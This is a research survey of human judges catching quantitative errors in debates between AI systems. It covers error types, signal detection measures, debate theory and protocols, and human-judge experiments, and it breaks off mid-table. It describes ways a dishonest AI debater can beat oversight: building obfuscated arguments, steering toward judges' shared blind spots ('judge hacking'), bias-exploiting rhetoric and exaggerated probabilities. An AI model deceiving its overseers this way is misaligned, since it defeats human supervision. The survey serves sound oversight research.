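# How well human judges catch quantitative errors in arguments between AI systems

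## What a debate judge must check and how success is measured

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Arguments between capable systems will often depend on a number, such as a rate or the result of a calculation, and a judge who cannot tell when that number is wrong has little protection against the debater who supplied it.

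There is little direct evidence on how well human judges catch quantitative errors in debates, because few researchers have planted such errors and shown the debates to people. Most of what we know comes from related studies, in which people check a single model's answers, weaker models replace human judges, or psychologists test how well patients, doctors and jurors handle figures.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge's verdict

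Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the hope that two equally capable systems will show a less capable judge enough of each side's merits and flaws for the judge to pick the correct answer. The mathematical theory of debate covers the case where both systems argue as well as they can, so experiments are needed to find out what actual judges do. In a common variant, only one system proposes an answer and the other, the critic, assesses it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer as well as attack it.

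To test whether the second system adds anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines an everyday situation with the same structure, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Experimenters usually tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time they assign the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues intended this setup as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its outputs as the reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise treats consultancy as a simplified form of the oversight in that method.

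In open consultancy, the system argues for an answer it chose itself rather than one it was assigned. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) distinguish two uses of the term in *Confirmation bias*. Fabien Roger, who coined it, meant a consultant that developers had also trained to convince its evaluator, while Kenton and colleagues apply it to any consultant that picks its own side. A judge's score means different things in assigned and open consultancy. A judge who believes everything an assigned consultant argues will be right 50% of the time. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a participant could reach 75% by always deferring to the model. A score of 65% is therefore better than blind trust would achieve in assigned consultancy, but worse than it would achieve in that study's open consultancy.

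Judges' verdicts matter beyond the individual debate because developers could use them to train AI systems. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which systems debate, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the systems accordingly. Over many rounds, the systems increasingly do whatever wins. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over the course of training, and worry only about systematic ones. An occasional misread digit is a random error, but if most judges misunderstand the same kind of calculation in the same direction, training will reward arguments that fit the misunderstanding.

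A judge can wrongly accept a flawed argument or raise a false alarm by rejecting a sound one. Elasky and colleagues point out that a wrongful acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false alarm only withholds reward from a good answer. (They call a wrongful acceptance a "false positive" because they count acceptance as the positive verdict. Psychologists who count detecting a flaw as the positive verdict use the same term for a false alarm.) When Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges in open consultancy, the consultant was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training on such verdicts would risk amplifying the consultant's existing mistakes.

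All of these methods assume that a single human can clearly and correctly judge each of the small pieces into which a hard problem breaks down. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this assumption explicit and focuses on vague research questions on which experts disagree. Whether a judge can tell if a calculation is correct depends a good deal on where the error is, even though the assumption seems much safer for calculations because they are either right or wrong.

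### Three ways for a number to be wrong

In a group of 10,000 people, 1% have a disease. A test detects 90% of the people who are ill and wrongly flags 9% of those who are healthy. If one of the 10,000 tests positive, is that person more likely to be ill than healthy? *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) used these rates in a question about breast cancer screening. They suit a debate because the right answer surprises most people.

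Of the 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are healthy, and the test flags 9% of those, which is 891. So 981 people test positive, and the chance that a person with a positive result is ill is 90/981, or 9.2%. The answer to the question is no. A debater on the losing side can reach "yes" by any of three mistakes.

| Kind of error | What the debater does | Stated chance of illness | What the judge must do |
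|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Writes 89 false positives in place of 891: 90/(90 + 89) | 50% | Recompute |
| Formula error | Reports the test's detection rate as the answer | 90% | Know the right formula |
| Input error | Uses a 10% illness rate taken from clinic patients: 900/(900 + 810) | 53% | Go to the source |

An arithmetic slip is a calculation carried out wrongly. The judge can check for one using a calculator and the figures in the argument, without any medical or statistical knowledge. But the judge must choose the right line to recompute, and a wrong figure may look plausible. For example, "about 89" false positives is correct for the 1,000 women in Gigerenzer's version, so a judge who half remembers the textbook example could find that number reassuring even where it is wrong.

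A formula error is a correct calculation of the wrong quantity. Recomputing exposes nothing here, because 90% is a true statement about the test. It is the share of ill people who test positive, and the question asked for the share of positive people who are ill. The judge has to know that these differ and that the second depends on how common the disease is:

chance of illness given a positive test = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.092

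This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence. Many well-educated people do not apply it unprompted. When Gigerenzer put the screening question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% of them answered between 80% and 90%. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) recounts an informal study by David Eddy with similar figures, in which 95 out of 100 physicians answered 70% to 80% when the right answer was 7.7%. Eddy attributed this to their confusing the detection rate with the quantity he asked for, and jurors have similar trouble with inverted probabilities. None of these doctors had an opponent pointing out the confusion, so the figures do not measure how a debate would go, but they do suggest that the mistake is systematic in the way Buhl and colleagues worry about. Unless the other side replies effectively, a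 debater who claims 90% will be confirming what many judges already believe.

In an input error, the formula and the arithmetic are right, but one of the numbers is false or does not apply to the question. Suppose the debater cites a real study in which 10% of patients at a clinic had the disease. In 10,000 such people, 1,000 would be ill, and the test would flag 900 of them, along with 810 of the 9,000 healthy people. The debater would conclude that 900 of the 1,710 people flagged, or 53%, are ill. That would be correct for patients at the clinic, provided the test works equally well there, but the question is about a different group of people. A judge can find the error only by looking up where the 10% came from.

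A judge who looks up the disease's prevalence must also see why the difference between 1% and 10% matters. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer cite a 1986 survey of German physicians in which only 13 of 50 respondents realised that a positive test result is more likely to be right when the disease is more common. A judge who doesn't know this might treat the difference as a quibble about sources.

A single answer can contain more than one error. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer interviewed a 59-year-old director of a university clinic and asked him for the chance of a spinal disease after a positive test. He multiplied the detection rate, 92%, by the share of people with the disease, 5%, and answered 0.46%. He had used the wrong formula and also made an arithmetic error by a factor of ten. A judge with a calculator would have corrected the answer to 4.6% and might well have missed the more serious error in the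 formula. The same man immediately solved a cancer problem presented as counts of people (15 ill among 315 with a positive test). How a debater presents the numbers therefore affects how much knowledge the judge needs, and a debater who wants to hide a formula error has a reason to prefer percentages.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Experiments on debate usually report the judge's accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a judge detects errors. Suppose two judges review the same 100 arguments, 50 flawed and 50 sound, and flag the ones they think are flawed.

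| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments flagged, of 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Sound arguments flagged, of 50 (false alarms) | 15 | 35 |
| Flawed arguments accepted (wrongful acceptances) | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Criterion, c | 0.14 | −0.90 |

Judges A and B are about equally good at telling flawed arguments from sound ones, but B is more suspicious. B therefore catches far more errors, even though A has higher accuracy.

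The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to studies of perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the underlying picture. Each argument strikes the judge as more or less suspicious. Flawed arguments seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge flags everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more flawed arguments and condemns more sound ones. The only way to catch more flaws and raise fewer false alarms at the same time is to reduce the overlap, which means seeing the difference better. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two group averages in units of standard deviation. If H is the share of flawed arguments that the judge flags, F the share of sound ones, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position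 on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For judge A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′, the difference between them, is 0.78 (calculated before rounding). For judge B, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52, so d′ is 0.76. A d′ of zero would mean that a judge could not tell the groups apart. The criterion c measures where a judge sets the threshold for flagging, and a negative value here means the judge flags readily.

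Which of these judges is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common flaws are. B catches 15 more flawed arguments than A but raises 20 more false alarms, so B is the better choice if a wrongful acceptance is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. In training it may well be, for the reason Elasky and colleagues give. The formula for the best threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accounts for both factors by multiplying the ratio of sound to flawed statements by a ratio of harms and benefits. If only 5 arguments in 100 were flawed, B would on average catch 1.5 more than A and raise 38 more false alarms, and a wrongful acceptance would have to be some 25 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify choosing B. A judge who accepted everything would be 95% accurate. For much the same reason, Elasky and colleagues decline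 to use accuracy, which rewards judges who settle on one verdict.

Experiments show that auditors' suspicion can change while their discrimination stays about the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's stated requirements. They varied how much detail each recommendation gave about its own checking. With the most detailed accounts, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Accuracy alone would not show that this drop came from false alarms, which rose from 39% to 60%. The auditors caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, and d′, which measures discrimination, went from 2.42 to 2.68.

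Those auditors were models, but Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a comparable shift in 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Participants who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than participants without AI help, yet the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d′. Judging word themes is very different from checking calculations, but the result is relevant to debate because it means that an AI system's advice can change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight of AI more generally.

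The same reasoning applies to any aid or instruction for judges. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a study in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. Telling debate judges to be wary of statistics could easily have a similar effect, leading them to reject more correct numbers as well as more wrong ones. To show that judges had become better at checking, an experimenter would have to test them on both sound and flawed arguments and find a rise in d′.

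d′ has weaknesses too. It cleanly separates discrimination from suspicion only if both groups of arguments follow normal curves of equal width. Graded ratings can test this assumption, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no verdicts cannot. d′ becomes infinite when a judge flags every flawed argument or none of the sound ones. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends, is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged and unflagged arguments, so that 50 flags out of 50 become 50.5 out of 51. d′ is also imprecise in small experiments. With 50 arguments of each kind, its standard error for judges like A and B is close to 0.3, so a gap of 0.02 between them is meaningless, and even a gap of 0.5 could be due to chance.

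### Rejecting an argument and naming its flaw

A high hit rate doesn't show why the judge rejected the flawed arguments. Judge B also flagged 35 sound arguments, so some of the 45 correct rejections probably had little to do with the actual errors. In the medical example, a judge might reject the figure of 50% because it looks suspiciously round. That verdict would be correct, but another debater could get past the same judge with a wrong figure that is less round, such as 53%.

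Chen and colleagues guarded against this by recording whether an auditor that rejected a bad recommendation also named the requirement it had broken. The auditor did so in 98% of cases, but the errors in their study were easy and the evidence was always visible. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict and seldom whether they find the real problem. They assembled solutions to hard questions with expert notes on each error, and scored models and some human experts on both tasks. On adversarially chosen medical questions, the clinician who served as the human baseline correctly identified the error in 34% of the flawed solutions, and the best model did so in 80%. Being good at one task did not always mean being good at the other. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was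 about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding where the flawed ones went wrong.

The hardest arguments in that collection were about computer code and reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them and the human experts in 26%, although the experts disagreed about what the faults were.

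Quantitative debates can produce the same situation. Suppose the debater who answers "no" to the medical question multiplies 1% by 90% and says that a person with a positive result has a 0.9% chance of being ill. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe this formula error as common among laypeople. The 0.9% is the share of all 10,000 people who are ill and test positive, and the true chance is ten times higher. The debater's answer is still correct, so a judge who accepts the argument is scored as correct, and in training the system would be rewarded for using the wrong formula.

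## What theory promises when a judge can check only one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued in *AI safety via debate* that a judge may not need to check every step of a long calculation. If an opponent who knows where the mistake is can lead the judge to it, checking that one step can settle the dispute.

### Following an error down to one number

Suppose a debater claims that the 1,024 numbers in a public record add to 52,200, when the true total is 51,200. The opponent asks for separate totals for the first 512 numbers and the last 512. The judge checks only that the two subtotals add to 52,200. If they do, at least one of them must be false. The opponent, who has added both halves, picks one with a false subtotal and asks for separate totals for its two halves, and so on.

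| Halvings so far | Numbers in dispute | Debater's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 52,200 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 26,500 | 25,500 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 13,700 | 12,700 |
| 10 | 700 only | 1,047 | 47 |

After ten halvings, one number remains. The judge looks it up in the record, finds 47 where the debater claimed 1,047, and decides for the opponent. That takes ten additions and one lookup, instead of the 1,023 additions and 1,024 lookups needed to add up the whole list. Thirty halvings are enough for a billion numbers. If the original total had been true, the opponent would have had no false half to pick, and the lookup would have confirmed the debater's figure.

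The debater can try to avoid being caught by spreading the extra 1,000 across the whole record. The opponent then follows whichever half contains more of the error, so the last number will still be wrong by at least one, but possibly by only one. A judge who accepts 48 when the correct number is 47 would decide for the wrong side, so the method needs a judge who checks the last number exactly.

Irving and colleagues use this procedure to count the prime numbers below some very large number. They also state a much more general result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. They model the judge as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows as a fixed power of the question's length and not exponentially. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. With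 one system supplying an answer and evidence for it, the judge can settle the questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. A reply from a second system extends the range further. In symbols, the answer after one statement and one reply is "yes" if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, if the first debater has some statement x about the question q such that no reply y makes the judge H say no. Each additional round adds another layer of this kind. With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding the best move in Go with a limit on turns is one such problem. A novice cannot tell which side is winning in mid-game, but can count the score after two strong players have finished.

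### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, which is a strong condition. It doesn't show that training will produce debaters who play this well. Irving and colleagues worry that two systems might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to one that starts lying again. They also present their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as something to test in each setting.

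The judge also needs evidence that neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if no one ever reveals the coin. The dispute over 1,024 numbers ends in a lookup, which helps only if the record is genuine and is the right one for the question. So even when a debate narrows an input error to a single number, such as the 10% illness rate taken from clinic patients, the judge may still have to find out where that number came from.

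Randomness causes another difficulty. Debaters can use halving to narrow their disagreement to a single time step if a simulation always runs the same way. But if every step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random draws so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. It matters for quantitative debates because many forecasts and risk estimates use simulations with random steps.

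Even where debate works, the complexity argument may not be the reason. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge that was also a program. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% after a debate in which the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%. Commitment also matters in the halving example, because the debater must state both subtotals before learning which one the opponent will attack. But *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later experiment with better baselines, found that debate barely outperformed combining the judge's verdicts over many random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed mainly to limit how far a debater could exploit the judge's quirks.

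### Why a wrong formula does not shrink

A sum can be checked in parts because the total is right whenever the parts are right and the judge has added them correctly. A wrong formula can give a wrong answer even when every number and calculation is correct. In the earlier example, a debater gives the medical test's 90% detection rate as the chance of illness. Asked to break this down, the debater answers that 100 people are ill, that the test flags 90 of them, and that 90 divided by 100 is 90%. The opponent can ask the judge to check any of these claims, but the judge will find it correct. The only false claim is the premise that this fraction answers the question, and splitting the calculation into smaller steps will never turn that premise into a number the judge can look up.

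*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the general form of this problem, which arose in tests with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters made claims that were each correct but misleading together, and the rules forced the honest side to dispute one of the correct claims. Barnes and Christiano then added a question to every round, asking which overall answer is better given the answers so far. Under that rule, the opponent in the medical debate can attack the step from the true 90% to the false conclusion, though the judge must still be able to follow the objection.

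A good opponent can help by asking how many healthy people the test flags, which can get the debater to concede that 981 people test positive and only 90 of them are ill. A layperson may well be able to follow that. But the opponent is then teaching the judge, and the theorem does not guarantee that a simple enough explanation exists or that the judge will accept it. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this gap, writing that narrowing a dispute works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that they did not know whether it works in general. Some arguments might depend on methods of probabilistic reasoning that a debater would first have to persuade the judge to trust.

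They were more hopeful about technical terms. A person who knows no advanced algebra can confirm that a conclusion follows from three statements that both debaters accept, even without understanding the statements. In the same way, a judge could apply Bayes' rule without understanding it if both sides agreed that it was the right rule, but in a dispute over a formula error, the sides disagree about which formula is right.

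### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The halving example also works only if the opponent can tell which half is false. This is easy for a sum, since anyone with a computer can add up the numbers. Barnes and Christiano found that in other debates, identifying the false part can be practically impossible.

Barnes and Christiano's debaters argued over physics questions, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At first the dishonest side won by being evasive or ambiguous, so they changed the rules. For example, they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, so that the opponent could not later change the meaning of an earlier statement. Exaggerated probabilities were another problem. If the honest figure is 98% and the dishonest debater claims 99.99%, a judge who simply rewards the better-sounding prediction will prefer the exaggeration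 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced win-or-lose verdicts on such claims with a scoring rule under which debaters do best by stating their real confidence.

None of this stopped what they named obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and neither can locate the flaw at reasonable cost. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build one:

1. Start with an answer that may be false.
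2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Defend the claim in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could build arguments of this kind for false answers to every physics question they studied. At the early branches, the honest debater could not see which half contained the mistake. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw, an opponent who guesses at each of ten halvings will find the flaw in about one debate in a thousand.

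They illustrate the problem with a huge number that both debaters know to be the product of smaller ones. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below a certain size and none above that size. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, a problem hard enough to protect encrypted messages.

The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments that each had about 30 steps with less than half written out. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. A short calculation supports them by showing that a judge who cannot tell 96% from 99% cannot tell whether a 30-step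 argument is probably sound. If the steps are independent, the whole argument holds 74% of the time when each step is 99% likely to be true, but only 29% of the time when each is 96% likely.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or so robust that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. Many quantitative arguments are neither small nor robust. For example, if a cost estimate multiplies 30 uncertain figures, a single figure that is ten times too large ruins it.

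### Two protocols that respond

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocol, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. However, the debater must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. For the 1,024 numbers, that would mean stating the running total after every entry. The opponent finds the first wrong total, and the judge checks that one addition. Obfuscation fails because any flaw must appear in a written step that the judge can check. A debater who claimed that the huge number has no factors would have to write out the test of every candidate, which would take far too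 long.

This protocol assumes that the full argument exists in a form people could check with enough patience, and that the debater can produce it. Experts often know things that they cannot justify with such an argument. The mathematics allows for human judgements that vary randomly from one occasion to the next, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras verified the main theorem for that case with the proof-checking program Lean. They argued that two competing systems are needed because the classic theorems about a single system convincing a sceptical checker fail when the computation has to consult human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended single-system protocols to such computations.

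Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid writing everything out. One system, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover has the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. The debate continues on the chosen claim, and a human judges the last claim.

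Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw from both sides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can keep up with the prover on average using only somewhat more computation than the prover does.

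An honest prover can win only if it knows the answer to every smaller question it raises and its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts cannot produce a large doubt about the whole. If each part of a stable argument has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. Overturning the majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that the majority verdict is wrong is at most 20%.

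Long calculations are less stable than this. If a result needs both halves of a calculation to be right, a 5% doubt about each half can become a 10% doubt about the result, so ρ is 2 at every level. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels, which is 1/2,048 for ten halvings. Such a low guarantee hardly matters for a plain sum, which the estimator can recompute, but it could matter a lot for a long chain of estimates. The protocol rejects arguments that are less stable than the rules allow, even correct ones, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated arguments.

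An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the error and repaired the proof by using each claim's separate probability.

Neither protocol protects against a judge who is consistently wrong about the final step. The mathematics defines correctness by human judgement, so a mistake that people make consistently counts as the right answer. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes every debate protocol proposed so far, including these two, as insufficient in some way.

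### When judges share a mistake

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote among several judges might reduce error. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. This reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, and it fails if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose all three share a blind spot that covers 5% of questions and err independently on the rest, so that each still errs 10% of the time. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more judges with the same blind spot can't bring that below 5%.

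On questions that most people get wrong, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge. In David Eddy's informal study, 95 in 100 physicians greatly overestimated the chance of illness. If three judges were drawn at random from a similar population, their majority would be wrong 99% of the time. A debate could improve on that only by changing individual judges' minds before the vote.

AI judges share many of their errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the most accurate panel of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model was right 89.55% of the time. Three equally accurate judges would have reached about 97% if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges from the same model family, and found that mixing families did not make errors independent.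 These figures do not carry over to people, whose errors may be more varied, but they show how far a real panel can fall short of the accuracy predicted by assuming independent errors.

A shared blind spot becomes more dangerous when debaters can learn where it is. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argued in a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), that debaters can steer an argument towards the questions that judges get wrong. A mistake that affects 5% of ordinary questions might then decide most debates. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this problem judge hacking in the paper behind the talk, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that rhetoric designed to exploit common biases moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage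 points towards the side that used it.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify an error that jurors share. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a first test of several jury designs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best results for human panels. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven AI judges drawn from five different models, but it did not raise accuracy in panels made up of copies of one model. In those single-model panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. The debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims that the jury would misjudge, so the results describe a jury's average performance and don't show how it would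 do against a debater trained to exploit it.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) instead accepts that judges have blind spots in unknown places. He assumes that people are wrong on at most some small fraction ε of questions, and lets the opponent overrule the judge's answers on any set of questions no larger than that fraction. The debater can win only with an argument that would survive those answers being wrong. Suppose people routinely confuse a test's detection rate with the chance of illness. If questions of this kind are rare enough, the opponent can strike out the judge's mistaken answers to them, and an honest debater would then have to reach the conclusion another way, for example by counting people.

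The fraction depends on which questions one counts. People might err on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet but on nearly all the strange questions that trained debaters choose to ask them. Irving notes that a low error rate on ordinary questions would therefore not make the protocol safe. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that no experiment can measure ε, because many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. Dai also asked whether the opponent could overrule the answer to every question relevant to the debate, since those would be a tiny fraction of all possible questions.

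Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this option was not amazing. It finds roughly the largest ε at which the protocol is still useful, which may have little to do with how often judges are wrong.

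Dai's first objection is weaker for arithmetic and standard formulas than for most subjects, because the correct answers are known. An experimenter can plant a misplaced digit or an inverted probability in a debate and count how many judges miss it. But to estimate the error rate that matters for training, the experimenter would have to plant the kinds of mistakes that debaters trained to win would choose.

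## Debate and consultancy experiments with human judges

Nobody appears to have planted numerical errors in debates between AI systems and counted how many of them human judges miss. A search of preprints from June 2025 to late 2026 found no such study, but a single search can't rule one out. Researchers have instead asked people to judge debates about short stories, COVID-19, new technologies and detective puzzles, where the right verdict does not depend on a calculation. These experiments still show how often laypeople side with the wrong AI system and how hard it is to change the mind of a judge who starts out wrong. Two other projects, one on computer code and one on mathematics, came closer to testing how well judges catch quantitative errors.

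### Stories the judge could not read

The early experiments used reading comprehension tasks. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed one- and two-turn debates to people who lacked full access to the text. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates did not make people more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the text but hid it from the judge, and debate did better than consultancy.

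Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study that took more than a thousand hours of judging. They used science-fiction stories, typically about 5,000 words long, with hard questions about the plot. In debate, two copies of a model that had the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy as it argued. Both kinds of transcript were limited to 900 words, so a debate did not give the judge more to read.

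Judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on the set from which Khan and colleagues drew their questions, so debate brought judges close to readers' accuracy. Readers would probably have scored higher than 89% on the questions in the experiment, because every careful reader had answered those correctly. Khan and colleagues trained 30 recruits as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their verdicts well, so the judges were not ordinary laypeople.

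The judges also had help that they would not have when checking a calculation. When a debater quoted the story, a program compared the quotation with the text and marked it as verified if the words matched. Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still mislead the judges by choosing passages selectively, but could not win by inventing a quotation.

A quotation checker, which only matches quoted words to their source, would catch few of the errors in the medical example. The debater who writes 89 false positives instead of 891 can quote the 9% error rate accurately, because the mistake is in the multiplication, which someone would have to redo to check. The debater who gives 90% as the chance of illness quotes the test's detection rate correctly but misstates what it measures. The checker would catch an invented illness rate, which is one kind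 of input error, but it would approve the 10% rate from the clinic because that figure does appear in the study.

Quantitative disputes also put the judge at a different disadvantage. Khan and colleagues wanted judges who lacked information but were otherwise as capable as the debaters. Once a debater produced the right passage, the judge could read it as well as anyone. In a dispute over a formula, the judge may have all the numbers but not know how to use them.

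### Judges who begin with an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm views. From 650 candidates they selected 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, and showed them claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Judges gave an initial verdict, went through three rounds with one or two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then decided again. They could question the models, which had sources to cite.

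Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 among sceptics, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change. Across the two topics, debate led by 4 to 10 points.

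The consultancy results also allow a rough estimate of wrongful acceptances and false alarms, because Rahman and colleagues broke them down by whether the consultant was right. Adding up the groups gives this:

| The consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge accepted it | Judge rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 218 | 84% | 16% (false alarms) |
| The false answer | 230 | 63% (wrongful acceptances) | 37% |

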